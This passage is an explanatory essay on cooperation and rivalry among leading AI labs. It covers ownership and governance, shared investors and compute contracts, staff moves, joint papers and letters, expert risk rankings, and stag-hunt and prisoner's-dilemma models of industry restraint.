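# Cooperation and alliances among leading AI groups, and the events that could break them

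## The groups, and what cooperation between them means

A small number of companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They sell rival products and recruit from the same pool of researchers. Some of them also own shares in one another, belong to the same safety bodies and make similar promises about how carefully they will work. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level yet reached, and a leading AI group, or lab, is an organisation that trains such models. In late 2026, the leading groups are six American-owned organisations and a handful of Chinese developers.

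### Who they are and who controls them

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019. In October 2025 that arm became a public benefit corporation, a kind of company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's whole board and can replace directors at any time. These powers come from special voting rights. At the restructuring, the foundation held only 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27%.

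This check is weaker than it sounds. At the restructuring, all but one of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and a second was due to leave it within a year. The Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, to its board, but he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. The Foundation might well lose money by ordering OpenAI to slow down, since its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026).

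Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has seven founders who left OpenAI in 2020. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that they jointly own a company holding one special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investors who bought shares when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November cannot outvote the founders or the trust. It is less clear how far the trust could restrain the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He also thinks the trust looks like a good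 body for corporate governance but not much like one for AI safety. The trustees listed in CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* (a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a physicist) fit that description fairly well.

The rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, in February 2026. It has since dissolved xAI as a separate company, and RB.RU's *Илон Маск ликвидировал xAI* reports that the business is now called SpaceXAI. Elon Musk holds about 82% of SpaceX's votes, according to NewsBreak's *Who Owns xAI in 2026?*, so any promise the group makes depends in practice on him. Reports differ on his share of the equity (42% in the NewsBreak article, 46.4% in Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk holds only 46.4% of SpaceX*), but the difference hardly affects his control.

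Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, is the AI laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes. Mark Zuckerberg also holds a majority of the votes at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. No single shareholder controls Microsoft, which has a large stake in OpenAI and also trains its own models.

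The main Chinese developers include two large internet companies, Alibaba (the Qwen models) and ByteDance (Doubao), and three younger specialists: Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM) and DeepSeek, which grew out of its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. Founders and private shareholders run these businesses from day to day. But a Chinese company must register a chatbot with the state before offering it to the public, so the state also has some control over them.

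### A ladder of cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, wrote in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that cooperation between AI companies means each develops AI responsibly "with the understanding that others will do likewise". For them, responsible development included testing a system for safety and security while building it, and being willing to delay its release or abandon the project if it fails.

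This definition leaves open where the understanding comes from. One company may have watched another and drawn its own conclusions, or the two may have signed a contract, and these are very different things to rely on. The possibilities can be pictured as a ladder with five steps. For example, two bakers on the same street might both want Sundays off, but each fears that the other would take the Sunday customers.

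1. Talking. The bakers grumble to each other about Sunday work. Each learns something about the other, and neither owes the other anything.
2. Acting alike without agreeing. One baker closes on a quiet Sunday. The other sees the dark window and closes the next week too. Either can reopen without breaking his word, because he never gave it.
3. Promising publicly. One baker hangs a sign in the window: closed on Sundays. His customers can now hold him to it, but his rival has promised nothing.
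4. Agreeing mutually. The two shake hands on it: I close if you close. Each promise now depends on the other, and if one baker opens, the other is free to open as well.
5. Agreeing with checks and penalties. They ask a neighbour to walk past every Sunday, and whoever is open pays a fine. The bakers no longer need to trust each other very much.

The steps measure how far each side can count on the other, not how much good the arrangement does. A lab that keeps a strict rule on its own, on the third step, may do more for safety than five labs that hold each other to a trivial one. Higher steps are also not always lawful. Competing shops that agree on their opening hours can break competition law, while shops that happen to close at the same time without an agreement do not.

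In the AI industry the third and fourth steps are the easiest to confuse, because companies that make the same promise in the same week look as if they have agreed on something. The difference is whether each company made its promise conditional on the others', and whether the others accepted. Anthropic's statements of autumn 2026 illustrate this. In an essay of 12 September, quoted in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Deliberately limiting the speed of AI progress for this reason is called pacing. On Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus, Anthropic will bring in embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's) whatever its rivals do, but it will pace only if the rest of the industry does too.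 So its commitment to evaluators is a public promise, the third step, and its position on pacing is an offer to move to the fourth.

Amodei's message on the day of the listing sounds stronger. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe, and that neither business nor political pressure will change this. He attaches no condition about rivals. The two statements may be compatible if the listing-day promise is about whether Anthropic's own systems are ready and the prospectus is about the speed of the whole field. Either way, the promise stays on the third step because Anthropic itself decides when it is confident enough.

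### Safety, capability research and lobbying

Two labs can cooperate closely on one subject and refuse to discuss another. Cooperation on safety includes warning each other about an attack, comparing methods for testing dangerous behaviour, or both holding back a risky release. Cooperation on capability research would mean sharing the training methods, chip designs and data that make models stronger. The groups can also lobby governments together, either for a law or to avoid one.

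Commercial rivals have the most reason to refuse to cooperate on capability. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the Anthropic prospectus, the core of the company's business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company in that position can welcome outside evaluators and call for a common pace while still guarding its training methods as closely as any other company.

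The first two subjects overlap, though. Christiano's early work at OpenAI was on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. It helped to establish reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The same method made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. A lab that shares a safety technique may therefore be helping other labs build better products, which is one legitimate reason for caution even where everybody agrees that the safety gain is real.

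Lobbying can work for restraint or against it. Askell and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which argued in 2018 that facial recognition invites abuse and called for a law requiring every company to invest in safeguards. They explain that safeguards may cost a company more than they bring in if it cannot be held liable for the harm and no rule forbids the misuse. On the ladder, Microsoft was in effect asking the state to supply the fifth step, the checks and penalties, because companies cannot easily supply it themselves. But companies can also lobby together to weaken a safety law, in which case close cooperation goes with less safety. Whether joint lobbying is evidence of shared caution therefore depends on what the companies asked for.

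### Ties, alliances, norms and fractures

A tie is a lasting economic or social link between groups, such as a shared investor, a supply contract, or staff who moved from one to the other. Askell, for instance, later went from OpenAI to Anthropic. Ties can make cooperation easier, since former colleagues can contact each other directly, but a tie alone doesn't oblige anyone to be careful. Anthropic has done business with both Meta and SpaceX, according to The Straits Times, but that doesn't mean the three have agreed on anything about safety.

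An alliance is a standing arrangement with named members and stated commitments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, is the best-known example. Alliances vary in how much they commit their members to do. One whose members have promised only to meet and exchange papers is a weak form of cooperation, even if its founding statement is ambitious.

A shared security norm is a protective practice that each group follows partly because it expects the others to follow it. Every lab also has selfish reasons to guard its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. A lab that would protect its weights just as well if all its rivals grew careless is protecting its own business rather than following a shared norm. The norm is the extra care a lab would drop if the others stopped, and an outsider usually can't see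 how much that is until one of them does stop.

Fracture means a lasting loss of cooperation, in which members leave an alliance, stop sharing information or stop following a norm. Ordinary rivalry, such as launching a model to spoil another lab's announcement or hiring away its best engineers, leaves existing cooperation in place. A passing quarrel interrupts cooperation only briefly. For example, two chief executives might insult each other in public and a joint meeting might fall through, but the labs hold the meeting a few weeks later and resume sharing information.

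The founding of Anthropic shows why these terms need care. Seven people left OpenAI and started a fierce competitor, but the split happened inside one company. It didn't end any cooperation between two groups, because Anthropic didn't exist yet, and it created personal ties between the two companies.

The word "lasting" in the definition is hard to apply, because nobody can tell on the day of a walkout how long it will last. For events of the past few months, it is often possible to say only that cooperation stopped and has not yet resumed.

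### How experts rank the danger of racing

Whether cooperation matters depends on how much harm competition between developers could do. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts this and many other questions in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds (here three), see one another's ratings and reasons between rounds, and may change their answers.

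One of the 24 risks in the study was "competitive dynamics", defined as AI developers or state-like actors racing for advantage by building and deploying AI quickly, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided their probabilities among five levels of harm for the years 2025 to 2030. The top level, catastrophic, meant for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. All the experts, whatever their field, were also asked to name the three risks that worried them most.

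These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5), business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe with pragmatic efforts | Experts naming it among their top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | outside the five most chosen |
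| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% | outside the five most chosen |

Competitive dynamics shares the highest severity score, but it does not rank highest for the chance of catastrophe, and the panel as a whole did not put it among its chief worries. Part of the reason may be that only experts on a given risk rated its severity, while the whole panel chose the chief worries. Another possible reason is that racing harms people indirectly, by leading groups to release unsafe systems, and experts asked for a top worry tend to name a direct threat such as a weapon or a cyberattack.

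The fall from 16.6% to about 7% is the most interesting figure for anyone who hopes the groups can cooperate. It is among the largest falls in the study, and it takes competitive dynamics below 10%, while dangerous capabilities and weapons stay above. Saeri and colleagues caution that the study cannot separate several possible explanations. The experts may have thought racing was unusually easy to fix, they may have believed remedies were already under way, or the number may have fallen further simply because it started high. Saeri and colleagues also deliberately left "pragmatic" efforts vague, so one expert may have imagined a treaty and another a voluntary code.

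The percentages are only averages of opinion, and the 95% interval around the 16.6% runs from 12.0% to 21.6%. The financial threshold for a catastrophe is also fairly low for this industry. The Tech Portal values Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic at more than $100 billion each, at the share offering price. Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. And because the definition of competitive dynamics includes states as well as companies, some of the 16.6% presumably comes from competition between the United States and China, and would remain even if every lab in California stopped competing.

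The ranking is probably more reliable than the numbers, and so are the experts' views on responsibility. For nearly all the risks, they assigned a high or primary share of responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI, together with governments and regulators. Saeri and colleagues add that a developer who slows down alone loses ground, while everyone gets the benefit. This is a collective action problem, because all developers would gain from restraint but each has a reason not to restrain itself alone.

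## Investors, computing and staff that the groups share

Training a frontier model takes more money and chips than a young company can find on its own, and most companies that have plenty of both also build models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each develop AI and run a large cloud business, which rents out computing power in its data centres. Labs that need investment or computing power therefore tend to get it from competitors.

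### Who owns, supplies and sells for whom

Anthropic's ties are the best documented, because a company that lists its shares has to publish a prospectus describing its owners and main contracts. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes the shareholdings from the final prospectus, and *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times) covers the October draft. The figures for Microsoft and OpenAI come from Microsoft's quarterly filing, as reported in *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (Infobae, 2026).

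| Tie | Size | Date | Who depends on whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon owns part of Anthropic | 14.6%, about $161 billion at the offering price | November 2026 | Amazon gains and loses with Anthropic's share price |
| Google owns part of Anthropic | 13.4%, about $147 billion at the offering price | November 2026 | Google gains and loses with Anthropic's share price |
| Anthropic rents computing from Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic needs the chips and pays even if it leaves them idle |
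| Anthropic rents computing from Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | The same |
| Anthropic rents computing from SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2026 into 2029 | Anthropic needs the chips; SpaceXAI gains a very large customer |
| Anthropic rents computing from Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Commitment as of October 2026 | Anthropic needs the chips and pays even if it leaves them idle |
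| Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude | About 44% of Anthropic's revenue | January to September 2026 | Anthropic needs their customers; they keep a fee |
| Microsoft owns part of OpenAI | About 24% | September 2026 | Microsoft gains and loses with OpenAI's value |
| OpenAI pays Microsoft for computing and a share of revenue | $10 billion in one quarter | July to September 2026 | Each needs the other; this is almost 11% of Microsoft's revenue |

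Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the holders of this class of stock are mainly business partners, and a share generally gains a vote only when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon invested largely through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Exchanging all of them would take its stake to 23.6%, but the notes convert only while the stake is at or below 12%, and Amazon chose not to waive that limit. (Amazon's stake is already 14.6%, so the limit presumably uses a different count of the shares.) Google has a similar limit of 14.99%, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026).

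Musk's company SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic but also rents it computing power on Nvidia chips. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts the price at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is more than the combined minimum Anthropic owes Google and Amazon, its two largest outside shareholders, which is roughly $1.4 billion and $0.9 billion a month if the payments are spread evenly over their terms. It is also more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which was $16.8 billion on Mowshowitz's figures, or $5.6 billion a month.

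An earlier version of this deal, worth up to $45 billion, let either side leave with 90 days' notice, according to *Meet the father of Claude*. That page comes from an investment firm, inter.capital, so it is not the strongest source. The two companies have since amended the deal and may have removed the clause. If it is still in force, Anthropic could have three months to replace one of its largest suppliers after a falling-out.

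The cloud companies also bring Anthropic customers. A business can buy Claude through its existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft account. It then pays the cloud company, which deducts a fee before handing over Anthropic's share. Such sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023. By 2025 they made up 47%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), and the fee was about 16 cents on each dollar of sales. The share was 48% for the first half of 2026 and 44% for the first nine months, which implies about 40% in the third quarter. Anthropic may be starting to depend less on this channel, though one quarter is limited evidence.

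These sales give the cloud companies information as well as fees. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that they can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms, and that what they learn could help their own competing products. The cloud companies also sell rival models. Amazon (2026) reported in its third-quarter results that it had added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Bedrock, its service for running AI models. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, but it also sells models from Anthropic's main rival and makes its own, called Nova.

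Microsoft's tie to OpenAI is older: it invested $1 billion in 2019 and became OpenAI's only cloud provider. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* reports that the relationship grew tense as OpenAI came to need more computing than Microsoft could supply, and that OpenAI made deals with Microsoft's competitors. The two companies spent almost a year in difficult negotiations before the restructuring of October 2025. Since then Microsoft has given up its exclusive position, and its stake has fallen from about 27% to 24%.

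OpenAI and Microsoft have become less exclusive partners and more direct competitors while doing more business than ever, so the size of a contract is a poor guide to how close two companies are. In 2025 OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. It will also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. The share is reportedly 20%, but neither company has confirmed this. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft made more from OpenAI last quarter than from Xbox, or from search and advertising.

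Several investors now back more than one lab. In November 2025 Microsoft promised Anthropic up to $5 billion and Nvidia promised it up to $10 billion, and both bought more shares in the private sale alongside the listing. In February 2026 OpenAI announced investments of up to $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. Google bought into SpaceX in 2015, long before SpaceX owned an AI lab. In China, Alibaba has invested in its competitors Moonshot and Zhipu.

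Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report in January 2025 on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had gained rights to some of the labs' revenue, certain rights of consultation and control, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The labs had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the same three partnerships and concluded that none qualified for a merger investigation. It accepted that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, but not control. Both authorities finished before the labs signed the much larger contracts of 2026. Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, who opened the FTC inquiry when she chaired the agency, said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts"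 that regulators had worried about.

### Dependence on Nvidia

Nvidia designs the chips that most frontier models run on. Meta, SpaceXAI and OpenAI rely on it heavily, although OpenAI has also ordered chips from AMD and is designing its own with Broadcom. Google depends on Nvidia the least, because it trains Gemini on its own tensor processing units (TPUs).

Anthropic uses Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's chips, but its recent contracts lean towards Nvidia. The SpaceXAI capacity runs on Nvidia chips, as does most of what Microsoft rents to AI companies. A Wall Street Journal passage quoted by Mowshowitz gives figures that total $86 billion for Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. Together, these contracts come to around $250 billion, slightly more than Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google and Amazon. The balance should later shift away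 from Nvidia, since Anthropic expects to spend a further $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU capacity that arrives between 2028 and 2031.

A lab that switches from Nvidia to chips designed by AMD, Google or Amazon still depends on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures advanced chips for all four. Some chip suppliers also finance their customers. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC took part in the $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares, and Anthropic will spend a good part of what it raises on chips. Critics call such arrangements circular deals, according to Hindustan Times.

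Sharing a supplier does little to bring AI labs together. When chips are scarce, an order from one lab makes others wait longer. Nvidia might lose from a disaster that turned the public against AI, but in an ordinary year it earns more when every lab builds faster. If it has any influence over the industry's pace, it would probably push for speed.

### Founders and staff who moved

The best-known personal tie between two labs links OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders held central positions at OpenAI before leaving over a disagreement. Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research, and Tom Brown was the first author of the paper on GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably as data, computing power and model size increase. Anthropic therefore started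 with much of the knowledge behind OpenAI's main product.

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied the common explanation that the split was a protest against OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said that arguing for years with somebody else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. If that is right, the founders left because they did not trust OpenAI's leadership to carry out the vision they wanted. They know the people at OpenAI unusually well, and this may make them trust those people less.

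Others have also left OpenAI to start or join competitors. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018, started xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI the following year. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable future systems, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic within weeks. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief technology officer, left in 2024 and each founded a competing company.

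Figures on ordinary staff are harder to find. The venture capital firm SignalFire published some in its *State of Talent Report* of 2025, which it compiled by tracking people's careers. It estimated what proportion of new employees were still with each company after two years:

| Company | Still employed after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

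SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was almost eleven to one. Size may explain part of this imbalance, since the two older labs employed far more people who could leave. Anthropic was also growing fast, and employees whose shares keep rising in value have a reason to stay. The figures predate Meta's expensive recruiting of rivals' researchers in the summer of 2025, so the order may well have changed.

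If staff really do move mostly from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to Anthropic, Anthropic would learn much more about how those companies test and guard their models than they would learn about Anthropic. Employers try to slow such moves with agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. California does not enforce these agreements, but Britain can, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some of its British staff to them for up to a year.

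### Joint papers and open letters

Researchers at rival labs have published together for about as long as the labs have existed. In 2017 Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* with Leike and Shane Legg of DeepMind. The paper was an early step in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method both labs now use in nearly all of their competing products.

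A more recent example is *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 position paper whose roughly forty authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. It argued that developers should preserve the chance to read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. A position paper is easy to write together because nobody has to reveal a training method, and it commits the authors but not their employers. Still, the authors had to agree on a text about a weakness in all their companies' products, which they could hardly have done without discussing that weakness in some detail.

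Open letters are even easier to sign, and their demands vary widely. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published one calling for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had registered xAI as a company earlier that month, signed it, as did many academics. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and no leading lab paused.

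Two months later those three heads (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei) did sign a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It is remarkable that competitors would sign such a claim about their own product. But signing didn't commit them to any particular action, so the statement still counts as talk on the ladder of cooperation.

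In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, most from OpenAI and a few from Google DeepMind, called on AI companies to let workers raise concerns about risk without retaliation. That September, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading labs urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to guard against catastrophic harm, but he vetoed it. Many of these people were publicly contradicting their own employers, since OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the bill.

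In February 2026, the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop certain limits on military use of its models. Hundreds of Google employees and dozens at OpenAI signed a letter titled *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to keep to the same limits. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon within days. Altman said it contained equivalent protections, which many critics disputed. Staff at competing labs can evidently organise quickly across company lines. It is much less clear whether they change what their employers do, since executives have mostly left it to staff to sign the letters that require real sacrifice.

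### Whether the ties make the groups cooperate

Shared investors and staff plausibly help the groups cooperate. A company that owns a seventh of its rival loses money if the rival fails, and former colleagues at different groups can discuss a problem without going through lawyers first.

Amazon and Google would both lose money if Anthropic's value fell, but the loss would be fairly modest for companies of their size. Before the final price was set, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* put Amazon's stake in Anthropic at about 5% of Amazon's own market value and Google's at about 4% of Alphabet's. Both bought cheaply, at conversion prices that Infobae gives as about $2.09 and $5.05 a share, against an offering price of $83. Amazon could comfortably survive a paper loss of $140 billion, almost nine-tenths of its holding's value, and the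 rest would still be worth the $18 billion or so that it has put in.

The stake also slightly reduces what Google loses by holding back when the business goes to Anthropic. Economists call a shareholding without votes a silent financial interest. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (O'Brien and Salop, 2000) sets out the standard analysis, in which the holder cannot tell the other company what to do but cares about its profit in proportion to the stake. Roughly, Google wants to maximise its own profit plus 0.134 times Anthropic's. Suppose Google delays a Gemini release to do more safety testing, and $100 million of profit goes to Anthropic as a result. Google gets back about $13 million of that as a shareholder, and somewhat more through cloud fees and rent. If the customers go to OpenAI instead, Google gets back nothing as a shareholder. Anthropic has no comparable stake in Google,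 so it bears the whole loss when it delays a release.

The same reasoning worries competition economists, because an owner of two rivals may want them to compete less. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, estimated that overlapping shareholders had raised US airline fares by 3% to 7%. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) reanalyzed the airline evidence and attributed the pattern to the airlines' market shares instead of their owners. Economists still disagree about whether the effect exists, even in an industry with decades of price data. In AI, weaker competition could also look very much like caution, since a lab might delay a model to test it or because a shareholder wants less competition. Distinguishing the two would require knowing what the lab did with the extra time and whether its prices rose.

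There is better evidence that dependence gives leverage. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. The board had complained of his lack of candour, not of a particular safety decision, so this is not a clear case of an investor overriding caution. But it suggests that an investor who also supplies computing can have a lot of influence without a vote. Anthropic's use of nonvoting shares may therefore not be enough to limit the influence of Amazon and Google.

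Microsoft and OpenAI's close tie also led them to set up a joint board to review the safety of new models before release, but Microsoft, which had a product to launch, bypassed it. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it.

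Personal ties have a mixed record as well. During the same crisis in 2023, Reuters reported, OpenAI's directors approached Amodei about replacing Altman and merging the two companies, and he declined both. A board would be unlikely to make such a proposal within days to a competitor it did not know, so the old connection probably made the approach easier. The joint papers are perhaps the strongest evidence for the optimists, because OpenAI and Anthropic researchers keep writing together although neither company owns a share of the other. But people who choose to work on safety tend to have similar concerns wherever they work, and these researchers might have met at conferences even if they had never been colleagues.

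It is hard to test whether ties make labs more likely to warn each other about dangers or match each other's precautions by comparing pairs of labs with and without ties. The six leading American groups make only fifteen pairs, and if staff moves count as ties, there is probably no untied pair. Tracking the same pair over time could help more. If two labs shared more about incidents after a contract or a wave of hiring began, and less after it ended, that would suggest that ties help. The SpaceXAI contract is a decent test because it joins two companies whose leaders had little previous reason to help each other. Outsiders can follow the payments in Anthropic's accounts, but they would also need a record of what each lab told the other, which the labs do not publish.

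One effect of the contracts is to discourage restraint. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon about $2.3 billion a month on average whether or not it uses the chips, in addition to what it owes Microsoft and others. Hindustan Times quotes Amodei as saying early in 2026 that a company can go bankrupt if it overestimates its growth by a year when buying computing. If Anthropic slowed the training of new models, it could use many of the chips to serve existing customers, and it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But if a rival released something better in the meantime, many of those customers would leave, and Anthropic would still owe the payments.

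## When it pays rivals to hold back together

If every other group slowed down with Anthropic, Anthropic's customers would have no better model to switch to, and it could meet its fixed payments much more easily. Whether restraint pays therefore depends on what a company expects its rivals to do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, helps show when a company can rely on a rival's promise and when no promise would be enough.

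### A game for two companies

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to restrain development or to race. The numbers stand for everything a company cares about, including profit, reputation and the chance of a disaster. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does best if both restrain. But if B races, A would rather race too and get 2 instead of 1, so A has to estimate the probability p that B will restrain. Restraint is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. The two are equal when p is 50%, so restraint is better if A thinks B is more likely to restrain than to race. At 70%, restraint is worth 3.1 and racing 2.7, while at 30% they are worth 1.9 and 2.3. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a deer only together but can each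 catch a hare alone.

Now suppose a breakthrough makes winning alone more valuable, and the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5. Racing is now worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is 1 more than restraint whatever the value of p. A should race even if it is certain that B will hold back. B reasons the same way, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 2 although both could have had 4.

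Cooperation can therefore break down because the companies stop trusting each other or because the reward for racing ahead grows. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which has happened, since a company that wants the reward can always claim that it no longer trusts its rival. Inspections and frank conversations can restore trust, but they don't solve the second problem, because in a prisoner's dilemma a company can gain by racing even when it knows that its rival intends to hold back.

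Repeating the game favors restraint even with the larger prize. Suppose the companies choose again every year, and either will race forever once the other has raced. If A races alone, it gains 1 point this year (5 instead of 4) but loses 2 points in every later year (2 instead of 4). A therefore does at least as well by holding back if it gives each year at least a third of the weight it gives the year before. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid AI progress could make the game more like one played only once, because a company that gets far enough ahead need not fear what its rival does next year.

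### Five factors and the payoffs they change

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. Trust is the probability p, and each of the other four changes one payoff. The table below starts from the first game and improves one payoff at a time by half a point for both companies. It shows how much trust each company then needs in order to hold back.

| Factor | What changes | Trust that restraint requires |
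|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises; no payoff changes | 50% |
| Shared upside | Both restrain: 4 becomes 4.5 | 40% |
| Low exposure | Lone restrainer: 1 becomes 1.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Lone racer: 3 becomes 2.5 | 40% |
| Shared downside | Both race: 2 becomes 1.5 | 33% |

Real events usually change several payoffs at once. If customers pay more for safe systems, the payoff from restraint rises whether or not the rival also holds back. If the law makes developers pay for the harm they cause, racing becomes less attractive whatever the rival does. A market in which the winner takes nearly everything makes racing more attractive. If it raises the lone racer's payoff to 3.5 and cuts the lone restrainer's to 0.5, A needs to be 75% sure that B will hold back before it makes sense for A to do the same.

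Shared downside is the least intuitive of the five, since it makes cooperation easier by making its failure worse. But an AI disaster might harm everyone even if only one company raced, so the payoff for holding back alone falls too. If fear of disaster lowers that payoff and the payoff when both race by half a point each, A still needs to be 50% sure that B will hold back. A company that thinks it could race safely by itself would not be deterred. Restraint gets easier only when a lone racer also expects to suffer, which lowers the required confidence to 40%.

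Trust and payoffs also affect each other. Askell and colleagues point out that when a company visibly trusts its rival more, the rival has a reason to trust it in return, and that distrust spreads the same way. They recommend some forgiveness, because otherwise a misunderstanding can start a spiral of distrust that neither company wanted.

The same table can account for shareholdings between groups. Once Google counts its 13.4% share of Anthropic's payoff, it needs to be only about 38% sure in the first game that Anthropic will restrain itself, while Anthropic still needs to be 50% sure of Google. In the prisoner's dilemma, Google's stake cuts its gain from racing from 1 point to 0.6, but removing the gain would take a stake of one third. Cross-ownership might therefore steady an arrangement that already depends on trust, but at its present size it probably couldn't preserve one if the prize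 for racing were much larger.

### Close rivals, hostile rivals and informed rivals

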